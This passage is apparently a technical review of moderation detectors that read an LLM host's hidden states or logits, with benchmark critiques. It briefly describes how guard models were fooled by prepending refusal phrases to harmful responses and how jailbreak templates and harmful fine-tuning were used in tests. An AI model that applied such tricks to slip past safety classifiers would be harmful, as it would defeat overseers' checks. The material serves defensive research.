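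| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 0.0 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 |
| Jailbreaks with prompt templates | 76.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 100.0 | 91.4 / 53.5 |
| Harmless prompts the host refused | 84.4 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 |
| Harmful prompts the host accepted | 45.5 / 93.9 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 59.4 / 54.6 |

Latent Guard did better in eleven of the fifteen comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. But it had an advantage because some of its examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts. The refused harmless prompts in the test came from XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming words, and other XSTest prompts went into the harmless average. Sorry-Bench supplied both accepted harmful prompts for the test and refused ones for the harmful average.

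Latent Guard's advantage disappeared on less familiar data. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, Llama Guard 3 flagged 7.4% of safe prompts and missed 52.8% of unsafe ones. With Qwen2 as the host, Latent Guard flagged 19.9% of safe prompts and missed 66.0% of unsafe ones. With Llama 3, it flagged 16.5% and missed 68.3%. With Llama 2, it missed only 27.3% of unsafe prompts but flagged 64.7% of safe ones, so a threshold of zero was clearly wrong for that host.

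A second outside test used OpenAI's moderation dataset. Latent Guard with Qwen2 caught 21.5% of unsafe sexual content, while Llama Guard 3 caught 92.4%. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from the category (they mention 50) to the harmful average, Latent Guard caught 94.1%. They report results only for unsafe items in this dataset, so some of the gain may have come from flagging more text of every kind.

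Latent Guard withstood one kind of tampering. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but its harmfulness scores for them barely changed.

### What a trained probe can still recover

The first-token state may still contain information about harmfulness despite Zhao and colleagues' finding. The cluster score compares whole vectors, so it mainly reflects the property that affects them most. A probe can give more weight to a property with a smaller effect if that helps it predict its training labels.

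As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that the first-token state has only two coordinates, refusal and harmfulness, and that refusal varies more. Refused harmful prompts average (4, 1) and accepted harmless prompts average (−4, −1). A detector built from the difference between these averages scores each prompt's state as 4 × refusal + harmfulness and flags the prompt if the score is positive.

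Llama 3 refused the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an ordinary options trading strategy. If its state were (3, −1), the detector would compute 12 − 1 = 11 and wrongly flag the question. If a host agreed to write a fake news article about a candidate and its state were (−3, 1), the score would be −12 + 1 = −11, and the detector would miss a harmful request.

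A detector that used only the second coordinate would classify both prompts correctly. To learn to do this, a probe needs training examples in which harmfulness and refusal differ, such as alarming but innocent questions and harmful requests that the host fulfils. With few such examples, a probe can reach high accuracy by detecting refusal, and it will then repeat the host's mistakes. Human labels help only where they disagree with the host's behaviour. Operators can check for this problem by measuring the probe's error rates separately on prompts the host accepts and those it refuses. Wu and colleagues did not divide their results this way.

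Better training data cannot help if the host does not register the harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the host registers the harm but does not act on it. The paper also withdraws its own attempt to distinguish them with a probe transferred from other data, so the two cases are hard to tell apart in practice.

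The kind of harm may also be less distinct in the first-token state. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for several risk categories in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A refusal looks much the same whatever the reason for it. Even so, the Jigsaw category classifiers in Legilimens ranked comments well, so a trained probe can recover much of this detail.

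*Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) obtains the same information differently, by comparing new prompts with known toxic ones. Its method, ToxicDetector, has a language model summarise the known toxic prompts as short descriptions of their aims, such as committing crimes. It then takes the host's state at the last token of each description and of the new prompt. At every layer, it computes the inner product of the new prompt's state with each description's state, and gives the largest value to a small neural network. ToxicDetector was 96.4% accurate on RealToxicityPrompts, with a false positive rate of 2.0%. Because its inputs measure similarity to known harmful aims, it should depend less on refusal, but the evaluation did not test this.

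### Detecting toxic prompts from first-token logits

Some detectors work at the same point but use the host model's output scores, or logits, for the first response token. One is MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), by Hu and colleagues. They reasoned that a model may assign an unusually high probability to refusing a toxic prompt even when it answers it.

The first direct test of this idea used 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts. Llama 2 generated 100 responses to each prompt, and the number of refusals, with the best threshold, classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. Generating that many responses per prompt is impractical for a moderation service. The logit of "Sorry" as the first token did about as well, at 81.0%, and requires no sampling.

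MULI uses the whole vocabulary. If the host gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ*, the detector computes its log-odds

*xᵢ* = ln *pᵢ* − ln(1 − *pᵢ*)

and rescales them by the mean and standard deviation in the training data. The toxicity score is a weighted sum, *w* · *x* + *b*. Training chooses the weights *w* and the offset *b* to minimise the classification loss plus *λ* times the sum of the absolute weights, with *λ* = 0.001. This penalty, known as the lasso, pushes most weights to zero, so that the verdict depends on relatively few tokens.

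Hu and colleagues trained MULI on ToxicChat's 4,698 benign and 384 toxic training prompts, and separately on 6,535 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. The table shows the share of toxic test prompts that each detector caught.

| Test set and false positive rate | MULI | Llama Guard | OpenAI Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, 1% | 81.2% | 49.7% | 39.0% |
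| ToxicChat, 0.1% | 42.5% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1% | 88.7% | 67.5% | 81.6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.1% | 66.9% | 7.3% | 63.7% |

MULI's training data came from the same source as each test, which gave it an advantage. When trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M instead, it still caught 33.4% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When trained on ToxicChat and tested on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it caught 31.3%, less than half of what the OpenAI Moderation API caught. The figures at the 0.1% rate are also imprecise, because that rate allows only about five false alarms among ToxicChat's benign test prompts.

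MULI's performance depends on the host model. On ToxicChat, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of toxic prompts it caught ranged from 46.1% with Llama 2 13B to 3.0% with the smallest Flan-T5. The models that better resisted jailbreak prompts generally made better detectors, which fits the idea that MULI picks up an inclination to refuse. But with GPT-2, an early model with no training in refusal, MULI still caught 9.4%, more than Llama Guard did. Some of the signal must therefore come from elsewhere, such as words that tend to follow toxic text. Storing Llama 2 7B's weights at lower precision reduced the share caught from 43.9% to 18.2%.

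The learned weights also suggest that refusal is only part of the signal. In the detector trained on all of ToxicChat, "Unable" and "Cannot" were among the 1% of tokens that counted most towards toxicity, but "Sorry" had a weight close to zero. Refusals don't always begin with an obvious word. In ten refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined, "sorry" was the third token, and the word that declined the request, such as "cannot", began at the seventh.

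MULI's worst errors resemble the two in the invented example. It gave the benign prompt "Tell me something risque" a toxicity score of 7.45, one of the highest among benign prompts. It gave the toxic prompt "Provide the best version of Walter whites recipe" a score of −2.04, one of the lowest among toxic prompts. That prompt alludes to a television character who makes methamphetamine. Hu and colleagues do not report how the host answered either prompt, so these cases are only suggestive.

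### What logits lose and gain

Most chat models compute logits by rescaling the final hidden state to a vector *h*′ and multiplying it by a fixed matrix *U* with one row per vocabulary token, so the logits are *Uh*′. A weighted sum of logits, *w* · *Uh*′, equals (*U*ᵀ*w*) · *h*′, which is a weighted sum of the entries of *h*′. A linear detector on the logits for the first generated token is therefore also a linear probe on the rescaled final hidden state behind that token.

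MULI's log-odds come close to this. When *pᵢ* is small, ln(1 − *pᵢ*) is nearly zero, so *xᵢ* is approximately the logit minus a term that all tokens share. With the logits themselves, MULI caught 80.7% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 81.2% with log-odds. With plain probabilities, it caught only 1.1%. Most tokens have probabilities so close to zero that the differences among them barely affect a weighted sum, but taking logarithms preserves these differences.

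The complete set of logits therefore discards little of the information in the final state. However, a detector that uses only these logits has no access to earlier layers, which a hidden-state probe could use, and if it is a weighted sum, it lacks the flexibility of a nonlinear classifier. Logits also arrange information by its effect on the next token, so a property with little influence on that token may be hard to find in them. Their advantage is that each weight corresponds to a readable token, so an operator can see which tokens affect a classification most. MULI needs the logits for all tokens, so a service that reveals only the few most probable ones would not be enough.

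### Comparing whole openings

A single first token can be ambiguous, since "I" may begin either "I'm sorry" or "I'd be happy to help". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, compare the probabilities of whole opening phrases instead. One set of phrases, *R*, resembles refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that", and another, *A*, resembles agreement. The score of a prompt *x* is

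*s*(*x*) = ℓ(*R*, *x*) − ℓ(*A*, *x*)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the host gives to the phrases in a set. If the refusal phrases average −1.2 and the agreement phrases −2.0, the score is 0.8. The method flags prompts whose score exceeds a threshold.

Unlike MULI, Prefix Probing makes the host process extra tokens, because the probability of each word in a phrase depends on the words before it. The host can reuse its processing of the prompt, so the check took between 3 and 15 milliseconds in the eight hosts tested. Prefix Probing needs no trained classifier. A search builds phrases token by token, using a few dozen labeled prompts, and keeps those whose average log-probability differs most between harmful and benign prompts.

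Yang and colleagues tested Prefix Probing on five datasets. Its average F1 ranged from 78.6 with Qwen3-32B to 86.1 with Qwen2.5-72B, while Qwen3Guard 8B and WildGuard both scored 85.6. Their detailed comparison with guard models used only the three hosts on which Prefix Probing worked best. On WildGuardTest, which contains many adversarial prompts, these hosts scored 80.8 to 82.1, against 89.7 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Prefix Probing also outperformed HSF, an earlier method that trains a small classifier on hidden states, in all eight hosts, where HSF's average F1 was between 73.3 and 75.8. This result compares two complete methods, so it does not show that output probabilities contain more information than hidden states.

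Searching for phrases helps most when a refusal does not start in the usual way. For Qwen2.5-72B, handwritten phrases gave an AUC of 0.912 and searched phrases 0.915. For Qwen3-8B, handwritten phrases gave 0.299, which is worse than chance and means that harmful prompts usually scored lower than benign ones. Searched phrases raised the AUC to 0.840. Qwen3 is a reasoning model, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and phrases that worked for reasoning models transferred poorly to ordinary chat models. This is probably because a reasoning model's first generated token begins its reasoning instead of its reply. Whether the host will refuse may not yet be determined at that point, and findings from probing the first-token state of an ordinary chat model may not carry over well to a reasoning model.

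*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) again uses only the first token, but selects the words from data. Its detector, LADE, finds the 500 tokens whose average probabilities differ most between harmful prompts and the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest. This contrast favours tokens whose probabilities depend on more than the presence of a dangerous-sounding word. LADE then compares these tokens' probabilities for a new prompt with those for known harmful prompts, and blocks the new prompt if it is close enough to its five nearest neighbours.

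Lee and colleagues found that the larger set of tokens separated harmful from benign prompts well, but refusal words alone did not. They also chose the tokens with one model and applied them to another, in every pairing of six models, and report consistently high accuracy. Tokens can transfer this way because two models can share the word "danger" even when their vocabularies differ. An operator who changes the host still has to run the known harmful prompts through the new model, but need not train a new classifier.

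## What the state behind the last generated token captures

The first-token state can at best indicate how the host model is about to respond. The last-token state comes after the response, so it can reflect what the host wrote. But it also depends on the prompt, so it can be hard to tell whether a classifier is reacting to the prompt or the response.

Whether the host's first token is "Sure" or "Sorry" depends on the request, but at the last token it predicts the same end marker after a recipe as after a refusal. Predicting that marker requires little information about harm, so the last-token state could in principle contain very little of it.

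### The same reply in two contexts

The reply "Yes, use the second one" is harmless if the user is choosing between two paints and dangerous if the user is choosing between two poisons. The model's internal state at the last token of the reply also depends on the user's question, so it can differ between the two cases even though the replies are identical.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of context on the states within an answer, although they studied deception and not harmful content. They trained five probes on the states of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on 27 scenarios, each in two versions with the same question and the same answer, word for word. Only the system prompt, which sets the scene at the start of the conversation, makes the answer honest in one version and deceptive in the other.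 The probes read only positions within the answer, so they could do no better than an AUC of 0.5 if the context had no influence on those states. Four of the five scored above 0.95.

Two of the probes read only the state at the last token of the answer. One compared that state with the averages of the honest and deceptive examples and was among the four. The other used logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum, and scored lower. The figures are rough because there were 54 test examples, but they show that the state at the end of an answer can depend heavily on what came before the answer.

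This dependence becomes a problem if a harmful prompt affects how a safe reply is classified. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a related effect in diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a response in parallel instead of word by word. Its classifier uses the states at the response positions before the model has produced any words there. Harmful requests scored highly whether the model later complied or refused, with a median of 0.998 for those it complied with. Harmless requests that the model refused had a median of 0.008, although a tenth of them scored above 0.917.

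The classifier in *Beyond the Prompt* is meant to detect jailbreak prompts, so a high score before a refusal is correct. If it were used to moderate responses, it would wrongly flag the refusal. The states behind a finished answer contain more information about the answer, so the last-token state in an ordinary chat model may be less prone to this error.

### A harmful subject or a harmful response

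A classifier on the last-token state might detect that an exchange touches on a harmful subject, or that the response itself is harmful. Detecting the subject is often enough for joint moderation, because an unsafe prompt makes the whole exchange unsafe. In response moderation, a classifier that detects only the subject would wrongly flag refusals, warnings and offers of help.

BeaverTails can be used to test whether a classifier recognises unsafe responses or only harmful subjects, because all its prompts are unsafe but only some of its responses are. A classifier that recognised only the harmful subject would give safe and unsafe responses similar scores, and its AUC would be close to 0.5. With LLaMA2 as the host, Wu and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.95, a false positive rate of 11.98% and a false negative rate of 11.35%. The last-token state therefore contains a good deal of information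 about the response. With the other four hosts, the classifiers flagged 11.5% to 16.6% of safe responses and missed 12.9% to 16.3% of unsafe ones.

Some of this success could still come from the prompts. If the most dangerous questions in BeaverTails more often have unsafe answers, a classifier could use the question to help predict whether the answer is unsafe. Training a classifier on the first-token state with the response labels would measure this, because that state contains nothing from the response. Wu and colleagues did not report this test.

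On the joint task, the LLaMA2 classifier flagged only 0.5% of safe exchanges and missed 0.3% of unsafe ones. It used the same position and the same type of network, but on that task the subject of an exchange is almost enough to predict its label.

An error rate of 12% matters more when the host rarely gives unsafe answers. Suppose it answers 1,000 harmful prompts and 50 of the answers are unsafe. At the BeaverTails rates, the response classifier would catch about 44 of the 50 but also flag about 114 of the 950 safe answers, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

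BeaverTails cannot show how many of these false alarms come from the prompt, because it has no safe responses to safe prompts for comparison. A modified version of the dataset gives some indication. In it, Wu and colleagues inserted the questions into jailbreak templates, which changed the prompt but not the answer to be judged. The false positive rate rose to 16.4% and the false negative rate to 14.8%, so the wording of the prompt seems to affect the verdict on the response.

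The opposite mistake is to treat a response as safe because it sounds like a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines the responses to harmful prompts in datasets used to train guard models. WildGuardMix contains no refusals labeled harmful, and GR-Train contains 114, or 0.58% of its refusals. A model trained on such data can learn that refusal wording means "safe". Adding a refusal phrase to the start of harmful responses led all seven guard models tested to label some of them harmless. A probe trained on similar data could learn the same shortcut, since the last-token state also depends on the opening words of the response.

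A better test would pair both harmful and harmless prompts with both safe and unsafe responses. If safe responses to harmful prompts trigger more false alarms than safe responses to harmless prompts, the prompt is probably affecting the verdict. Some of the unsafe responses should begin with a refusal and then give the dangerous instructions.

### Stored responses and the host's own

Legilimens trained its response classifiers on stored answers. Processing a stored answer gives the same states as generating the same tokens, apart from rounding. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) confirmed that replaying a model's own tokens reproduced a probe's scores, but in one specially trained model, the probe classified text by someone else with the same meaning differently.

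A probe can perform worse when the numeric precision differs between training and use. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, accidentally introduced such a mismatch, and their probe's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. An operator who compresses the host to save memory should therefore compute the training states with the compressed version, and should use the same chat template in training and deployment.

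But the host's own answers will rarely match the stored ones. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) compared stored and self-generated responses as training data for detecting hallucinations. They had Llama 2 13B write news summaries, replies in a conversation and restaurant descriptions, and annotators marked the claims that the source material did not support. They built a second collection from reference texts, using summaries that people had edited to introduce errors. For the other two tasks, they changed the source material so that an existing response no longer matched it.

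Probes trained on these artificial errors generalised poorly to Llama 2's own errors. Differences in style may be one reason. Errors inserted on purpose may also differ from those a model makes, and the correct texts in the artificial collection came from the reference data, not from a model.

Rathmayr and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their probe detects unsupported claims from the states of an "observer", a model that processes a response written by another model. They trained it on 15,090 responses and tested it on 2,700 others from the same six generators, and its AUC was 0.88 to 0.89 depending on the observer. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUC by about 0.02. A model's states can therefore contain useful information about text the model did not write, and a change of author need not reduce a probe's performance much. However, this probe averages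 the states of all response tokens at a middle layer, so the result may not hold for a single state at the last token.

Even when a probe ranks a new generator's responses well, its threshold may be wrong. About 35% of the test responses contained unsupported claims, but the rate was near 10% for two of the generators. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the F1 score on those two was 0.40, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 on the whole test set. Part of this drop occurs because F1 falls when the items to be caught are rare, but Rathmayr and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities became less accurate.

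A similar change occurs if a moderator's training data contains many unsafe responses but the live service produces few. The operator could set the threshold using a labeled sample of the host model's own answers. Training only on the host's answers would be harder, because a host that refuses most harmful requests produces few unsafe examples.

### Where a response ends

**Cut-off responses.** Bajwa and Poesio give indirect evidence that a probe can work on the state at the end of an unfinished answer. They trained their deception probes on statements with the last five words removed, and one last-token probe still did well on the complete answers in the 27 scenarios. On a second test set, where the honest and deceptive answers differ in wording, none of the five probes exceeded an AUC of 0.71. Adding truncated responses to the training data seems sensible for harmful content too, but this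 is an inference from the deception results. Each truncated response would need a new label, because the cut may remove the unsafe part.

Some chat formats use one marker to end a turn and another to end the whole text, and some add a line break after the marker. The last-token state comes before all of these. Software that takes the final position of a stored conversation will read a marker instead, and the classifier will fail if its training data came from a different position. Bajwa and Poesio had a related problem when they averaged over many tokens. Template tokens made up 53% of their training text for one task and weakened the signal, so they excluded those tokens. A classifier that reads one position can avoid the problem by using the last token before the first end marker, though this remedy follows from the definition of the last-token state rather than from a test.

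In a conversation with several turns, each response has its own last-token state, which draws on all the earlier turns. The classifier can therefore judge a short follow-up in context, but an earlier harmful request may also affect the classification of a later, harmless answer. BeaverTails consists of single questions and answers, so it does not test either effect.

The last position may also reflect recent text better than distant text. Bajwa and Poesio tested two last-token probes on sycophancy, where the assistant's agreement with a false claim appears in the final words. The better one had an AUC of 0.88 on arithmetic questions. Both scored only 0.69, the lowest of the five probes, at recognising high-stakes situations in conversations of several turns. These probes were trained on single messages, so the change of format may also have contributed. A moderation system could plausibly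 check for harmful content as each response ends, with labels that refer only to that response, but this too is an inference.

**Reasoning before the answer.** A reasoning model may discuss a dangerous request at length before it declines. The state at the end of the answer also draws on that reasoning, so a classifier could rate a safe refusal as more harmful than it is. The operator also has to decide whether the reasoning counts as part of the response, particularly if users can see it. The operator could read a second state where the reasoning ends and train a separate classifier for it. This suggestion is inferred from the architecture and has not been tested for moderation.

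**Tool calls.** An assistant that can send emails or run programs may end its turn with a structured command instead of prose. The last token is then often a closing bracket, and any harm comes from what the command does. The model may continue after receiving the result, so one user request can produce several last tokens. Reading the state at the end of each command would allow a check before the software runs it, though this is an inference.

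Some evidence suggests that a probe trained on ordinary use may not work here. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on normal tool use and tested whether they detected incorrect actions when someone manipulated the model. In one of the attack conditions, with Qwen2.5-14B, three simple measures of the model's uncertainty all outperformed the probe, including the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its command. The study tested for incorrect actions rather than harmful ones, but a moderator would face the same change from normal use to manipulation.

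### One joint classifier or two verdicts

An operator can moderate the prompt and response together with a single classifier on the last-token state, as Legilimens does, or run the prompt and response classifiers separately and flag the exchange if either classifier raises a flag.

If the prompt classifier flags a share *a* of safe exchanges and the response classifier a share *b*, the combined false positive rate lies between the larger of the two and *a* + *b*. If their errors are independent, it is

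1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*

With LLaMA2 as the host, the prompt classifier's false positive rate on Jigsaw was 8.83%, and the response classifier's on BeaverTails was 11.98%. The combined rate would be 8.83% + 11.98% − 1.06%, or about 19.8%. With the prompt classifiers for the other three prompt datasets, the combined rate would range from 12.9% for OIG-Safety to 27.3% for HateXplain.

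The effect on missed items depends on which part of the exchange is unsafe. The prompt classifier missed 16.56% of unsafe items in Jigsaw, and the response classifier missed 11.35% in BeaverTails. If the errors are independent, these rates give the following results.

| Prompt | Response | Correct joint verdict | Share the pair gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Pass | 19.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe | Flag | 10.3% |
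| Unsafe | Safe | Flag | 14.6% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Flag | 1.9% |

When both parts of an exchange are unsafe, it goes undetected only if both classifiers miss it. When only one part is unsafe, detection depends mainly on the classifier responsible for that part, though a false alarm from the other classifier occasionally gives the correct joint verdict.

These estimates are rough. The 11.98% comes from safe answers to unsafe prompts, and the rate may be lower when the prompt is safe too. Both classifiers read states from the same host, so they may make mistakes on the same exchanges. Such shared mistakes would reduce the combined false alarms but also let through more exchanges in which both the prompt and the answer are unsafe.

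To keep the combined false positive rate at or below 5%, an operator could set each classifier's threshold to flag at most 2.5% of safe exchanges. The combined rate then stays within the limit even if the two classifiers never flag the same safe exchange. But stricter thresholds make each classifier miss more unsafe items. A single joint classifier can use a looser threshold that flags up to 5% of safe exchanges.

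A single classifier can also combine weak signals. If a prompt and its response each score 0.45, two classifiers with thresholds of 0.5 let the exchange through, whereas a joint classifier could learn that the combination is suspicious. To learn this well, it needs training examples of all four combinations of safe and unsafe prompts and responses, but the joint training set in Legilimens contains no safe prompts with unsafe responses. Two separate classifiers can learn from separate collections of prompts and responses. They also show the operator which part of the exchange caused the flag.

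Wu and colleagues did not compare the two designs, so these advantages are inferences from how the designs work. The joint classifier's false positive rate of 0.5% can't be compared directly with 19.8% because it comes from a much easier test set. A fair comparison would test both designs on the same exchanges, with thresholds set to give the same overall false positive rate.

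## The 2024 accuracy comparison with seven moderation systems

Wu and colleagues compared Legilimens with seven moderation systems on eight test sets. They used LLaMA2 as the host model, trained a separate classifier on the training part of each dataset, and tested it on the rest. Legilimens had the highest accuracy on seven sets and the second highest on the eighth. The ranking is now out of date, but the approach is still current. In *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), Jiao, Liu and colleagues call internal states a promising foundation for detecting harmful content.

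### The baselines and the test data

Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API are toxicity classifiers. Llama Guard 2 is a Meta guard model built on Llama 3 8B. The creators of BeaverTails made BeaverDam-7B by fine-tuning the original LLaMA-7B to judge answers to questions. GradSafe detects unsafe prompts without a trained classifier, using differences in a language model's gradients, which describe how small changes to the model's weights would affect its error on a text. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 are general-purpose OpenAI models, which Wu and colleagues instructed to act as moderators.

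Four of the test sets are for prompt moderation, two for response moderation and two for joint moderation.

| Test set | Training / test items | Safe items | Unsafe items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 12,578 / 3,050 | Posts labeled normal | Posts labeled hateful or offensive |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 16,566 / 4,142 | Comments with a hate score below −1 | Comments with a hate score above 0.5 |
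| OIG-Safety | 19,769 / 2,000 | Texts labeled "casual" | Texts labeled "needs intervention" |
| Jigsaw | 239,204 / 59,801 | Comments labeled innocent | Comments with any of six toxicity labels |
| BeaverTails | 88,657 / 22,165 | Safe answers to unsafe questions | Unsafe answers to unsafe questions |
| BeaverTails, jailbreak version | 88,657 / 22,165 | As above, with the questions in jailbreak templates | As above, with the questions in jailbreak templates |
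| Joint set | 86,162 / 21,457 | Alpaca-GPT4 items | BeaverTails exchanges |
| Joint set, jailbreak version | 86,162 / 21,457 | Alpaca-GPT4 items | Exchanges from the jailbreak version of BeaverTails |

Two of the prompt sets omit borderline texts, which makes the task easier for any system. Each comment in Measuring Hate Speech has a continuous score, and Wu and colleagues left out every comment between −1 and 0.5. In OIG-Safety, they kept only the two labels in the table. Legilimens had its two best prompt moderation results on these sets.

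### Reported accuracy

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Legilimens | Best baseline | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 82.19 | 74.00 (GPT-4) | 71.40 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 90.48 | 77.85 (Llama Guard 2) | 77.85 |
| OIG-Safety | 94.67 | 79.35 (GPT-4) | 76.00 |
| Jigsaw | 88.39 | 78.26 (Perspective API) | 50.95 |
| BeaverTails | 88.11 | 89.50 (BeaverDam) | 77.38 |
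| BeaverTails, jailbreak version | 84.49 | 75.70 (Llama Guard 2) | 75.70 |
| Joint set | 99.56 | 75.50 (GradSafe) | 68.40 |
| Joint set, jailbreak version | 97.34 | 76.90 (GradSafe) | 66.15 |

Legilimens led the best baseline by 8 to 15 percentage points on prompts and by 24 points on the ordinary joint set. No baseline was consistently second. Two did best on data from their own developers, Perspective on the Jigsaw dataset, released by Google's Jigsaw unit, and BeaverDam on BeaverTails. Familiarity with a dataset and its labels therefore seems to affect accuracy a good deal.

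The systems also differed greatly in the kind of error they made, which accuracy doesn't show. On Measuring Hate Speech, six of the seven baselines missed a smaller share of the hateful comments than Legilimens. OpenAI's Moderation API missed 0.8%, compared with 10.5% for Legilimens. But those six baselines flagged between 30% and 55% of the safe comments, while Legilimens flagged 8.4%. Similarly, on HateXplain, GPT-4 missed 8.9% of the unsafe posts and Legilimens missed 20.7%, but GPT-4 flagged 47.7% of the safe ones.

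Safe and unsafe items are also much more evenly balanced in these sets than in most live services. If only 1% of comments were unsafe, more than 90% of Legilimens' flags would be wrong at the error rates it had on Jigsaw.

### Unequal training

Legilimens was trained on thousands of examples labeled under the same rules as the test items. Most baselines used a policy and threshold their developers had chosen for other purposes. The error rates on the four prompt sets suggest how poorly those choices could fit the test labels. Each cell gives the percentage of safe items flagged, then the percentage of unsafe items missed.

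| Test set | OpenAI Moderation API | Llama Guard 2 | Legilimens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 47.8 / 12.3 | 26.4 / 30.9 | 17.4 / 20.7 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 55.3 / 0.8 | 27.0 / 13.6 | 8.4 / 10.5 |
| OIG-Safety | 0.1 / 62.4 | 2.4 / 45.6 | 1.0 / 13.7 |
| Jigsaw | 10.6 / 34.8 | 2.6 / 91.9 | 8.8 / 16.6 |

OpenAI's Moderation API flagged more than half of the safe comments in Measuring Hate Speech. On OIG-Safety, it flagged almost no safe texts but missed most of the unsafe ones. An operator with some labeled examples could have adjusted the API's threshold for each dataset, much as training adjusted Legilimens. The comparison includes no AUC for the baselines, so it is unclear how much this would have improved their accuracy.

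Legilimens produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than Llama Guard 2 on HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and OIG-Safety, so Llama Guard 2 could not have matched it on those datasets just by changing its threshold.

But some of Llama Guard 2's errors probably reflect a different policy on what counts as unsafe. It missed 91.9% of the unsafe comments in Jigsaw, a dataset that labels insults and obscenities as unsafe. A guard model built for chatbot conversations may allow many of these by design. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 2 on Jigsaw's training data could have taught it the dataset's rules.

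A fairer experiment would have given the baselines the same training data. Wu and colleagues could have fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on each dataset, or trained their three-layer network on vectors from a small text encoder instead of LLaMA2. The second test would be especially useful because, if the small encoder did nearly as well, most of Legilimens' lead would come from the labeled examples rather than the host model's representation of the text. Without these tests, the comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

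Some baselines were also tested on tasks they were not designed for. BeaverDam judges answers to questions, but the four prompt sets contain no answers. GradSafe was designed to detect unsafe prompts, not to moderate responses.

The instructions given to the GPT models caused a further mismatch. For prompt and joint moderation, Wu and colleagues asked the models whether the content was "related to sexuality, hate, violence, self-harm, and harassment". BeaverTails has 14 categories of harm, including financial crime, privacy violations, drug abuse and animal abuse. A model that followed the instruction literally could classify a question about money laundering as safe, although it would be labelled unsafe in BeaverTails. For response moderation, Wu and colleagues used a longer instruction from the BeaverTails creators that listed all 14 categories.

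GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI API and the Perspective API did poorly on the BeaverTails responses. They missed 76% to 91% of the unsafe responses and flagged only 6% to 7% of the safe ones. Wu and colleagues describe the three as close to random guessing and suggest that they may be unable to judge a response when the prompt is already unsafe. But if unsafe prompts had led them to flag responses indiscriminately, they would have flagged many of the safe ones. For the two APIs, which are toxicity classifiers, a more likely explanation is that dangerous instructions often contain no toxic language.

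### The joint set

Legilimens' largest lead, 99.56% accuracy against 75.50%, is the least informative because its classifier could do well just by distinguishing BeaverTails examples from Alpaca-GPT4 examples. The baselines had no opportunity to learn that difference.

The joint labels also penalise a baseline for passing a safe refusal, which would be correct in response moderation. The paper's figures make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. GradSafe's accuracy and error rates imply that about 45.5% of the BeaverTails responses are safe, and several baselines' joint results imply that about 52% of the joint test items come from BeaverTails. A system that judged every response perfectly but ignored the prompts would miss 45.5% of the unsafe exchanges. Its accuracy on the joint set would be

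100 − 0.52 × 45.5 = 76.3%

No baseline scored higher than this on the ordinary joint set. Their individual results also suggest that most of them were, in effect, judging only the responses. If a baseline gives an exchange the same verdict in both tasks, then its false negative rate on the joint set, in per cent, should be

0.545 × FNR + 0.455 × (100 − FPR)

where FNR and FPR are its false negative and false positive rates on the BeaverTails responses. The first term covers the unsafe responses it misses, and the second covers the safe responses it passes. For BeaverDam, the formula gives about 48%, and the reported rate is 47.5%. The other baselines fit fairly well too.

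| Baseline | Joint false negative rate calculated from response results | Reported joint false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 48% | 47.5% |
| GradSafe | 51% | 47.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 62% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84% | 83.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 87% | 87.0% |
| Perspective API | 92% | 92.7% |

An operator could use Llama Guard 2 for joint moderation by running it once on the prompt and once on the response, then flagging the exchange if either verdict was "unsafe". The close match in the table suggests that Wu and colleagues did not use the baselines this way. The joint results are therefore weak evidence of how Legilimens would compare with a guard model set up for joint moderation.

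Legilimens' joint result seems to come from a version that reads three blocks of the host model, because its error rates match the paper's separate results for *m* = 3. The default version, which reads one block, scored 99.63%, so the extra blocks make no practical difference.

### Checking the figures against each other

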